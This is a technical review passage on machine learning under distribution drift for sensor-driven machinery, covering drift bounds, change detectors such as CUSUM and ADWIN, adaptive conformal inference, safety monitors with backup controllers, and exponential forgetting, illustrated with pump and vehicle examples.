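Research on this problem began in the early 1990s. Helmbold and Long studied a fixed input distribution with a drifting labelling rule, and Bartlett then let the whole joint distribution drift. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) reports that Long later showed that a learner can achieve the rate $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, and that Barve and Long proved this rate is the best possible.

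That analysis measured drift by the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the changes in probability over all possible records and can greatly exaggerate a harmless change. Suppose a firmware update makes the vibration sensor in the earlier example report only even last digits instead of only odd ones, with no change in the pumps. The $L_1$ distance is then 2, its maximum, yet every threshold rule performs almost exactly as before.

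Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced the $L_1$ distance with the discrepancy, the largest change in risk for any candidate model:

$$\text{disc}(P,Q) = \sup_f |R_P(f) - R_Q(f)|.$$

In the firmware example, the discrepancy is close to zero for threshold rules. It would be large if the candidates included the rule "predict failure if the last digit is even", so the same drift can affect a richer set of models more. The drift error in the bound depends on the average discrepancy between the past distributions and the next one.

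Measuring this discrepancy requires outcomes. Another version compares the candidates' predictions with each other, so an engineer can estimate it from readings alone. For yes-or-no predictions, it is half the distance $d(S,T)$ used earlier for a single shift. It bounds the change in risk only if one of the candidates is the true labelling rule and that rule stays fixed. A tougher bearing could make 6 mm/s harmless without changing the readings, and this version would then be zero even though the labelling rule had changed.

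### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires $\Delta$, which engineers rarely know. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses a window without it. The algorithm starts with the newest record and repeatedly doubles the window. Before each doubling, it compares each candidate's average loss over the latest $r$ records with its average loss over the latest $2r$. If any candidate's two averages differ by more than four times the sampling margin, the algorithm stops and uses a window of $r$ records.

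They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. But the constant can matter, as the earlier example with steady drift in one direction shows if we use $\sqrt{d/r}$ as the margin and ignore random noise. At 2,048 records the averages differ by 0.10, below the limit of 0.28, so the window doubles. At 4,096 they differ by 0.205, above the limit of 0.198, so the algorithm stops. The total error there is about 0.46, or 2.4 times the best possible 0.19.

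The algorithm also has to find the largest gap over all candidates, which can be hard for complex models. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare only the models that ERM would choose. They fit one model to each window of recent records. A window passes if its model does almost as well on every shorter window as the model fitted to that shorter window. The method uses the longest window that passes, a rule they call "expansion until proven guilty". Changes that leave the best model the same don't shorten the window.

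Huang and Wang tested this on nurse staffing, using records of emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. Their method cost 3% to 64% less, depending on which alternative they compared it with. Any window also discards last summer's records just before they become useful again, which models designed for predictable change can avoid.

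### Weighting old records

A learner can gradually reduce the weight of records as they age instead of discarding them. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses ERM with weights $w_t$ that add up to 1, for which the effective sample size is $1/\sum_t w_t^2$. Equal weights on 500 records give an effective sample size of 500. If each record has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the effective sample size is about 199 even for an infinitely long log.

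They split the excess risk into a learning error, which depends on the effective sample size, and a drift error, which depends only on the weights and on how the distributions change. Their bound on the learning error holds for all weightings in a chosen family at once. An engineer can therefore try several weightings from that family on past data and pick one without invalidating the bound.

Brock and Nagler also allow dependent records, which the two window-selection methods do not, so their result is more relevant to sensor logs. Under suitable conditions, the main part of the learning error shrinks as fast as it would for i.i.d. data, even if dependence on the past fades slowly.

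Their analysis of abrupt change shows when to keep outdated records. Suppose $a$ records have arrived since the change, and let $D$ measure how far the best predictions moved. For a linear model with squared error and an unchanged input distribution, a window of $s \ge a$ records has an excess risk of order

$$\frac{c}{s} + D^2\left(1 - \frac{a}{s}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ reflects the model's complexity. With $a = 100$ and $c = 10$, a window that stops at the change has an error of 0.1. If $D = 1$, the best window is 105 records, which reduces the error only to 0.0975. If $D = 0.3$, the best window is 225 records and the error falls to 0.072. More than half of those records come from before the change, but the extra data are worth the small bias.

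One of the theorem's conditions is that two models that make similar predictions in one period must also make fairly similar predictions in every other period. Machinery may not meet this condition, because models that agree when vibration is below 5 mm/s may disagree completely once wear pushes it higher. The theorem also leaves the drift error as an unknown, so an engineer can't use it to predict that the next change will be large.

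### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

A machine in continuous use needs a good model at every step, not just at the end of the log. Dynamic regret adds up the extra loss over the whole run. If $R_t$ is the risk at step $t$ and $f_t$ is the model in use, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R_t(f_t) - \min_f R_t(f)\Big].$$

The comparison model can change at every step. Matching it is much harder than matching the best single policy in hindsight, the standard used in DAgger's guarantee.

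No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the risks change arbitrarily, so theorems assume a limit on the total change. This limit, the variation budget $V$, bounds the sum over all steps of the largest change in any candidate's risk. With steady drift, $V = \Delta T$, and using the best window throughout would give a total regret of order $T(d\Delta)^{1/3} = d^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

A better rate is possible for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Huang and Wang report that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi showed in 2015 that the best achievable regret for these losses is of order $\sqrt{VT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of parameters and noisy information about the loss's slope. For $V = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this is 100, or 0.01 per step, compared with about 464, or 0.046 per step, from the general formula with $d = 1$. Curvature helps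 because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a parameter error of 0.1 raises the loss by only about 0.01.

The average regret per step, $\sqrt{V/T}$, approaches zero only if the total variation $V$ grows more slowly than time $T$. A machine that settles down after installation could meet this condition, but one that wears at a constant rate can't.

Harmless movement can also require a large budget. For example, the best alarm threshold for a pump might move by 0.001 mm/s at every step for a million steps. It could alternate up and down, or it could move the same way for 100 steps before turning back. The total distance is 1,000 mm/s in both cases, but the alternating threshold is never more than 0.001 mm/s from where it started.

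Huang and Wang capture the difference by counting stretches of time in which the best parameters move less than the sampling error. The alternating threshold needs one such stretch, and the other needs about 10,000. Their regret bound for strongly convex losses is proportional to this count, up to logarithmic factors, and their method achieves the bound without being given the count in advance.

Most proofs of optimal rates of this kind require convex losses, which rules out neural networks. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) proves optimal rates for a class of neural networks that learn to generate data by gradually transforming random noise. The learner fits networks to histories of different lengths and shifts probability towards the networks that have predicted best. It doesn't need to know the drift budget. The proof assumes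 that training can find a nearly optimal network and that the environment doesn't react to the learner.

### A fixed rule with shifting inputs

A window is the right remedy when old records become false, but under covariate shift they can remain true and still be uninformative about new inputs, like the records from the two factories whose pumps had never vibrated above 5 mm/s. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, ask how many mistakes such shifts can force a learner to make.

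In this model, one unknown rule from the candidate set determines every outcome. An adversary can change the input distribution up to $n-1$ times without telling the learner, which divides the data into at most $n$ epochs. The inputs are i.i.d. within each epoch.

Three measures of the difficulty can be defined using a questioner who asks whether pumps with particular readings fail. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions the questioner can ask all at once such that every combination of answers fits some candidate rule. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number when the questioner asks them one at a time and can choose each after hearing the previous answers. It equals the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks every input can force the best deterministic learner to make. For the epoch dimension, the questioner asks a batch of questions in each of $n$ rounds and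 can use the answers from earlier rounds to choose the next batch.

Threshold rules on a scale from 0 to 8 mm/s have VC dimension 1, so a batch can contain only one useful question. A questioner who asks one question at a time can start with 4 mm/s, then ask about 2 mm/s if the answer is "fails" or 6 mm/s if it is "safe". The questioner can keep halving the interval forever, and both answers always remain possible, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With $n$ epochs, the questioner gets one useful question per epoch, so the epoch dimension is $n$.

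A digital sensor limits this. If its resolution leaves only 1,024 distinct thresholds, ten yes-or-no questions can identify the right one. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 10, and the epoch dimension stops rising after ten epochs.

Half-spaces are rules that divide the input space with a flat boundary. Their epoch dimension is $dn + 1$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs. With two inputs, temperature and vibration, the boundary is a straight line. The questioner then gets three questions in the first epoch, matching the VC dimension, and two in each later epoch, or seven after three epochs. Later epochs allow fewer questions because, once the learner knows the label of one point, no three further points can take every combination of labels.

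If the rule could change in each epoch, the total would be $n$ times the VC dimension, or nine in this example. The difference is greater for a table that records whether each of 20 alarm codes signals a fault. The learner must learn 20 entries in total if the codes' meanings are fixed, but 20 in every epoch if the meanings can change.

Aberlé and colleagues proved that an adversary can force a learner's expected number of mistakes to be at least about 0.32 times the epoch dimension, provided the number of records is at least the epoch dimension. Their learner makes at most $12(1+\ln T)$ times the epoch dimension in mistakes over $T$ steps, without knowing $n$ or when the shifts occur. For straight-line rules with three epochs and 10,000 records, the lower bound is about 2 mistakes and the upper bound is about 860. The upper bound falls to about 80 if the learner knows when each epoch begins.

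These limits are far apart, and finding efficient versions of the algorithm is an open problem. The result still gives a good reason not to discard old records automatically after an input shift, but it depends on one candidate rule being exactly right. If all the candidates are imperfect, a change in the inputs alone can change which one is best.

### Drift that the learner helps to cause

A controller's actions can add to the drift. Zaichyk combines both sources in a drift budget,

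$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t + \alpha\kappa_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the movement from outside causes at step $t$, $\kappa_t$ is the movement from the learner's action and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The unit is the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how easily data can distinguish nearby distributions. For normal distributions with the same spread, it is the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation.

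The bound covers the gap between two averages. One is the loss that the models had on the records they met in use, and the other is the risk of the same models one step later. The expected gap is at most of order

$$T^{-1/2} + \frac{C_T}{T},$$

plus a remainder that depends on the squared size of the control actions. Suppose wear moves the average vibration by 0.01 standard deviations per step and the controller moves it by another 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, $C_T/T$ is 0.02. The sampling term $T^{-1/2}$ falls to the same level after 2,500 steps, and from then on drift dominates, if the constants are similar.

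This guarantee concerns evaluation rather than regret, so a poor model can have a small gap if its performance is consistently poor. Zaichyk also warns that a better option may not be apparent from a record of losses. If a quantity alternates between 10 and −10, a model that repeats the last value has a squared error of 400 every time, whereas a constant prediction of 0 has a squared error of 100.

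Zaichyk states a matching lower bound: for a certain family of processes, no method can estimate the average next-step risk with an error below the order of $T^{-1/2} + C_T/T$. The construction uses many small movements out and back. A movement of size $\delta$ adds to the budget in proportion to $\delta$ but adds only about $\delta^2$ to the statistical evidence that it happened.

As stated, this lower bound seems too strong. An engineer can keep each model for one extra step and score it on the next record. The average of these scores estimates the next-step risk with an error of order $T^{-1/2}$ however fast the distribution moves, because only the last model lacks a next record. The proof assumes that two histories that differ in many movements have different average risks, but their upward and downward differences can cancel. The upper bound is unaffected, so $C_T/T$ is safer to use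 as an upper bound on the error from same-step losses than as a lower bound for every method. In Zaichyk's simulation with a neural network, a formula based on $T^{-1/2}$ and the two kinds of drift accounted for about 78% of the variation in the gap.

### Which quantities can an engineer estimate?

Model complexity is the easiest quantity to determine for simple rules, whose VC and epoch dimensions have exact formulas, while drift is harder to estimate. If a model's loss has risen steadily, comparing its loss on two blocks of 1,000 records centred 5,000 steps apart gives a useful estimate. At $\Delta = 0.0001$, the difference would be 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.04. But the theorems require a limit on the change at every step, and this comparison would not detect a distribution that moved away and came back between the two blocks.

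Mazzetto points out that a learner with only one sample from each distribution can't estimate the drift error from the data. But a manufacturer with 500 similar pumps can compare many readings from one week with many from the next. Even if outcomes are scarce, it can estimate the version of the discrepancy that uses only readings. Srikanth and Aggarwal also use a measure of variation that can be estimated from samples, based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the next. All such estimates describe past drift, so a bound on future errors also requires assuming that future drift will be no faster.

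Dynamic regret is also easier to estimate afterwards, because the best current model is unknown during operation. The engineer can later fit a model to each past period, using records from before and after it, and compare that model's losses on separate records with those of the model that was in use. The number of epochs is partly predictable, since factory staff know when they will install new pumps or software, but not when a seal will fail.

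Monitoring can reveal only part of the movement counted in the drift budget $C_T$. Zaichyk proves that any fixed way of summarising or partially observing the data can reduce the Fisher–Rao distance but never increase it. In a simulation, three increasingly coarse views of the same process captured about 76%, 55% and 33% of the true movement. A large observed movement is therefore evidence of drift, but a small one may only mean that the sensors miss most of it. Separating outside drift from feedback requires knowing what would have happened without the learner's actions. A manufacturer could estimate this by leaving some pumps under their old controller and comparing them with the rest.

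## Can a system detect that its predictions have become unreliable?

Engineers often can't predict how fast a machine will drift, but they can look for signs that it has. A drift detector compares recent data with a reference period and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. It can monitor the model's errors or inputs.

### Errors or inputs?

Prediction errors are the most straightforward quantity to monitor, according to *Change Detection fundamentals and applications to learning in nonstationary environments* (Boracchi, 2024). A true alarm then means that the predictions have got worse. But errors can be measured only once the true outcomes are known. The pump monitor predicts a week ahead, so outcomes arrive up to a week late. Failures are also rare. At ten failures per thousand weeks, a model that had begun to miss every failure would run for about 100 weeks on average before the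 first missed failure revealed the problem.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) shows how error monitoring works. After $i$ records, it computes the error rate so far, $p_i$, and the standard deviation of that estimate, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the lowest values so far and raises an alarm when

$$p_i + \sigma_i > p_{\min} + 3\sigma_{\min}.$$

Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If this happens after 1,000 records, DDM raises an alarm about 240 records later, ignoring random variation. If it happens after 10,000 records, the alarm takes about 640 records, because DDM averages the new errors with a longer history of lower error. Boracchi points out that DDM's rule also doesn't control the rate of false alarms. Engineers can instead use a moving average that gives recent errors more weight, and set its threshold by simulation to achieve a chosen false-alarm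 rate.

Input monitoring works without knowing the outcomes, so it can raise an alarm before anyone acts on a prediction. However, it can't detect a change in the relation between input and output if the inputs stay the same, as with the tougher bearings. Attackers can exploit this weakness. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) describes replay attacks, in which intruders record normal sensor readings and play them back while they interfere with the equipment.

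Input monitors also raise alarms over harmless changes. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the pole stayed safely upright even though the motion was very unlikely under the training distribution. The controller coped well with different masses but did worse as gravity increased. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't show which changes the controller can handle.

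The best choice therefore depends on what the engineer wants to know. In the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer consider errors a reasonable signal for when to update a model, but unsuitable for finding out whether the equipment has changed. A model's loss is only loosely linked to drift in the data, and the link depends on the type of model.

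### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from the 1950s and is still the standard method when engineers know what the data look like before and after the change they fear. Let $p_0$ be the probability density of readings before the change and $p_1$ the density afterwards. For each new reading $x_n$, the detector computes $\ln(p_1(x_n)/p_0(x_n))$, which is positive if the reading fits the changed distribution better. It adds this to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative:

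$$S_n = \max\Big(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\Big).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a negative total that later evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

Suppose a pump's vibration readings are independent and normally distributed around 2 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an engineer wants to detect a rise in the average to 2.5. The logarithm then simplifies to $(x_n - 2.25)/0.5$. Readings of 2.1, 2.6, 2.9, 1.9 and 2.7 contribute −0.3, 0.7, 1.3, −0.7 and 0.9, so the totals after each reading are 0, 0.7, 2.0, 1.3 and 2.2. The average contribution is −0.5 while the pump is healthy, which keeps returning the total to zero, but rises to +0.5 after the change, which makes the total climb.

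That average contribution after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a bound for each side of the trade-off. The average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ readings, and the average delay in detecting a change is at most $h/D$ plus a correction that doesn't depend on $h$.

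For one false alarm per million readings, the threshold is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$. To first order, the detector finds a shift of one standard deviation in 13.8/0.5, or about 28 readings. With the correction, the bound is 32 readings. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes 13.8/0.005, or about 2,760 readings. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising the threshold by 2.3, which adds about five readings to the delay for the large shift and 460 for the small one.

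Whether one false alarm per million readings is rare enough depends on the plant. With hourly readings, that rate means one false alarm in 114 years for a single pump, but one every twelve weeks for 500 pumps.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no detector with a given false-alarm rate has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore proposed judging detectors by their worst-case average delay. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024), Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

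The proof assumes that the engineer has the right $p_0$ and $p_1$, and a wrong guess can long delay the alarm. If the detector above is set for a shift of one standard deviation but the real shift is 0.1 standard deviations, the average contribution is still negative, at −0.4. By a standard approximation, the alarm would take about half a million readings. Engineers can run several CUSUMs in parallel, each set for a different shift, but this causes more false alarms.

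### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced by Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, doesn't require either distribution. It stores a window of recent values, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. After each new value, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares their averages. If the two averages differ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ at any split, it reports a change and drops the oldest values until no split shows such a difference.

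Boracchi illustrates this with the window 101010110111111. A cut after the ninth value gives averages of 5/9 and 1, a difference of 0.44. The window is too short for a reliable alarm. With Hoeffding's inequality, an allowance for testing every cut and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the margin $\varepsilon$ is about 0.99 for 15 values. The same pattern would have to be about seven times as long for the difference to exceed the margin.

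The remaining window contains the data to use for an update. ADWIN resembles the window-selection methods from the previous section, but it tests a single average instead of every candidate model. It therefore needs little computation, but it can miss a change that doesn't affect the average. If vibration started to swing twice as widely around the same average, ADWIN would not detect the change unless the engineer also monitored the size of the swings.

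### Why correlated readings mislead these tests

The margins and thresholds above assume independent data. Suppose a monitor compares the average temperature in two separate hours of the steady pump's log and raises an alarm if they differ by more than three standard errors. If the readings were independent, it would raise a false alarm 0.3% of the time. But the 3,600 readings in an hour are correlated and count as about 18 independent ones, so the true standard error is 14 times the one the monitor uses. As a result, it raises a false alarm about 83% of the time.

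CUSUM has the same problem. The steady pump's temperature is at least one standard deviation above its average about 16% of the time, and it returns slowly. During a typical return from that level, a CUSUM set to detect a shift of one standard deviation passes 13.8 within about 45 seconds, although nothing is wrong.

A better approach is to forecast each reading from the previous one and monitor the forecast errors, which are independent in this example. If the temperature suddenly rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the first forecast error is large, but later errors are on average only 0.07 of their own standard deviation higher than usual. If the temperature rises by the same amount gradually, there is no large first error, and detection takes roughly 5,500 readings, compared with 28 if the readings were independent. The delay is this long because the readings are so strongly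 correlated that 5,500 of them contain about as much information about the average as 28 independent ones.

It is also unclear what should count as drift in a single log. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) points out that stationarity describes what would happen over many repetitions of a process, whereas engineers usually have only one log from a plant. For example, a signal might start at 1 or −1 with equal probability and change sign once, at a random time. At every moment each value has a probability of one half, and the process is stationary, but every log of it contains an obvious jump.

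In the second example, the input distribution stays the same, but a random new labelling rule replaces the old one every $N$ steps. Each record, taken alone, has the same distribution, yet a model trained on one rule becomes useless when the rule changes.

Experiments confirmed that detectors respond to the individual log. A kernel change-point detector located a sign change to within two samples whether or not the underlying process was stationary. Given a sine wave with a random starting point, the detector marked every point as a change, even though a model could learn the wave from a few readings. Results from two standard stationarity tests didn't differ between stationary and non-stationary versions of these processes.

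Hinder and colleagues suggest testing whether the data have changed in a way that the current model can't handle without retraining. Their method fits a curve to the whole log and looks for structure in what the curve doesn't explain. They compared it with five established methods on three artificial signals, and it was the only one to detect a wave that suddenly skipped ahead. The comparison probably favored their method, because the fitted curve included sine waves and two of the three signals were periodic. Plant operators would have to know which patterns are normal before they could use it.

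### Conformal prediction

A drift alarm doesn't show how wrong the next prediction might be. Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability.

Suppose a model forecasts the temperature of a bearing, and an engineer has 99 calibration records that were not used in training. The engineer finds the 90th smallest of the model's 99 absolute errors on these records, say 2.1 °C, and gives every new forecast a range of ±2.1 °C. If the new record and the calibration records are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and falling within the range. This method works for any model, though a poor model produces wide ranges.

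The 90% is an average over calibration sets and new records. For i.i.d. records, the range from a single calibration set of 99 typically covers between 87% and 93% of new values. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input without producing degenerate ranges. The range could therefore be too narrow for nearly every reading from a hot bearing and too wide for the rest.

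The same ranking can serve as an input monitor. The monitor raises an alarm when a new input is stranger than 99% of the calibration inputs, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% for exchangeable data. Cai and Koutsoukos's *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) used neural networks to measure how strange each input was. In simulations, their detector had very few false alarms and short detection delays, and it ran about as fast as the models it monitored.

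Most sensor logs are not exchangeable, although all i.i.d. data are. If wear makes a model's errors grow, the newest error is the most likely to be the largest. In the steady pump's log, neighbouring readings should be similar, and shuffling would separate them.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021 for data that aren't exchangeable. It adjusts the width of the range after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the true value at step $t$ fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. ACI computes each range as if the target were $\alpha_t$, which it updates by

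$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and widens the next range. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001 and allows a slightly narrower range, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $T$ steps, the total change in $\alpha_t$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of all the terms $\alpha - \text{err}_t$, so

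$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, the next step can't be a miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty, the next step must be a miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

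If $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, so the average miss rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of the 10% target. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

It requires outcomes. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) proves a similar bound for outcomes that arrive $j$ steps late, with an extra term of $2(j+1)/T$. A delay of 100 steps adds about 0.02 to the bound when $T = 10{,}000$. Some outcomes never arrive, for instance if technicians inspect only the pumps that the model flags. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that misses with unrevealed outcomes have no effect on the observed data, so bounding their rate requires further assumptions.

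The bound also doesn't require the ranges to be useful. A method that included every value nine times out of ten and no value the tenth time would meet the 10% target exactly. A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of supply-chain data, ACI raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points on one badly shifted task with 45 possible answers, but its prediction sets contained about 30% of those answers. On a task with 459 possible answers, the sets grew to contain between 74% and 89% of them.

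### A safety monitor for unfamiliar conditions

Lin and colleagues built a monitor for cyber-physical systems whose readings depend on one another and whose conditions may change. It predicts danger directly instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. A neural network forecasts the machine's next five positions from its last five, and the monitor computes the smallest distance to any obstacle along that path. It then subtracts the required clearance and an ACI correction from that distance, and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

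The researchers tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was a small car in a corridor, which lost five of its 21 laser distance measurements or received noisy ones. The other was a race car whose controller had trained with one other vehicle on the track but faced up to five in the tests. The researchers also used incremental learning, training extra forecasting networks on cases with large errors.

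| Condition | Method | Violations predicted | Correct alarms | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements missing | Forecast only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With ACI | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With ACI and incremental learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy measurements | Forecast only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With ACI | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | With ACI and incremental learning | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
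| Up to five other vehicles | Forecast only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With ACI | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With ACI and incremental learning | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full monitor predicted nearly all violations, but on the race track about four in ten of its alarms were false. With five measurements missing, ACI alone and ordinary conformal prediction each caught 56% of violations. Most of the improvement came from incremental learning, which used data from the same unfamiliar condition. The monitor that caught 94% had therefore already had time to learn about the fault, and in a car that has just lost its measurements it would catch closer to 56%.

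ACI guarantees that its correction will be large enough in 90% of steps in the long run, whatever the distribution. But Lin and colleagues' runs lasted only 200 steps, and with their settings the bound guarantees only about 80% for a single run. They also assumed that the monitor knows the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles, but a monitor in a real car with failing sensors would not know them.

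### When the misses come together

A miss rate close to 10% over 10,000 steps can still include a long run of misses when they do the most harm. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\alpha_t$ at 0.1, there can be twelve misses in a row before the range includes every value. The run can be longer after a quiet period, because 500 hits in a row raise $\alpha_t$ to 0.6 and narrow the ranges, and 67 consecutive misses can then follow. For a car that makes ten predictions a second, those misses would last almost seven seconds.

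Misses are also likely to cluster in dangerous places, because the ranges are based on errors from the easier conditions that came before. Lin and colleagues saw their results drop suddenly when a vehicle reached a difficult part of the course, such as a sharp corner. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), which used conformal prediction to help a controller avoid obstacles, coverage improved later in the runs but fell short at the start, when a robot can hit an obstacle just as easily.

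A guarantee for every step requires assumptions about the data (*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, 2026), so researchers have looked for something between a per-step guarantee and a long-run one. One approach is to adapt faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adjusts past predictions when new data arrive, so that old errors don't slow the response to a change. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) calibrates separately for each operating mode that a second model predicts. A pump that alternates between idling and full load could therefore have suitable prediction ranges immediately after each switch. This helps with modes that have occurred before, provided the second model recognises them.

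Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) treats a forecast that is wrong by a centimetre the same as one that is wrong by a metre. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls this "severity-blindness". Severe violations can push a machine off course faster than ACI adapts, so the paper's update also depends on the cost of each violation. This controls both the frequency of violations and their long-run average cost. A single very costly violation is still possible, because a long enough safe period can offset it in the average.

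*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much larger prediction sets must be under a stricter rule that limits the total number of misses at every step. For example, if misses could never exceed 10% of the steps so far, none could occur in the first nine steps. Without assumptions about the data, the first nine prediction sets would have to include every possible value, which would not help a controller.

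### What can a machine do after an alarm?

Updating the model takes time and requires data from after the change, so the machine needs a way to stay safe in the meantime, and the simplest is often to slow down. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 3.3 seconds and 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but only 0.8 seconds and about 2 metres from 5 m/s. If each step in the monitor above lasted 0.2 seconds, its five-step warning would give the car one second, which is enough time to stop only from the lower speed. Slowing down also does relatively little harm when an alarm is false, which matters if four alarms in ten are false.

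Stopping completely isn't always safe. A stationary car on a freeway is an obstacle, a drone that stops its motors in the air will fall, and a pump may be cooling something that will overheat without it. The machine can instead hand control to a person, as the Zoox car did when a remote employee guided it out of the fire scene. That car had already stopped, but someone who takes over a moving vehicle needs time to understand the situation, so one second of warning is probably far too short.

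A machine can also switch to a simpler controller, such as one that keeps a drone level and lands it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) automates the switch. A learned function scores how safe the machine would remain under a backup policy, and ACI gives a lower bound on the score after the next planned action. If the bound falls below a set limit, the filter blocks the action and the backup policy takes over. The paper proves that, in the long run, planned actions break this limit in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. However, the limit applies to the learned score, which only approximates real safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses ACI in a similar way for robots that plan with a learned simulator. Larger errors in the simulator's predictions lower the safety estimate, so the backup policy takes over earlier.

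In both cases, the backup must be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. A drone that switches controllers 50 metres above the ground has time to level out, but one that switches at two metres may hit the ground first. The backup also needs working sensors. If a faulty height sensor triggered the alarm, a landing controller that relies on the same sensor will fail too.

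## How can a model keep learning after deployment?

Slowing down or switching to a backup controller can keep a machine safe for a while, but its model is still out of date. Online learning corrects the model with each new observation, usually giving older observations less weight.

### Exponential forgetting

Suppose a sensor has an offset $b$, the amount by which it reads too high, and a reference instrument gives a noisy measurement $y_k$ of that offset at each step. A simple online learner updates its estimate by

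$$\hat b_k = \lambda\,\hat b_{k-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_k.$$

The forgetting factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A measurement from $j$ steps ago has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^j$, so the weighted average age of the measurements is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ steps. If the offset rises by 0.01 units per step, the estimate lags behind it by $0.01\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ units. If the measurement noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$ units.

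| Forgetting factor | Lag | Noise | Combined error | Samples to correct 90% of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 22 |

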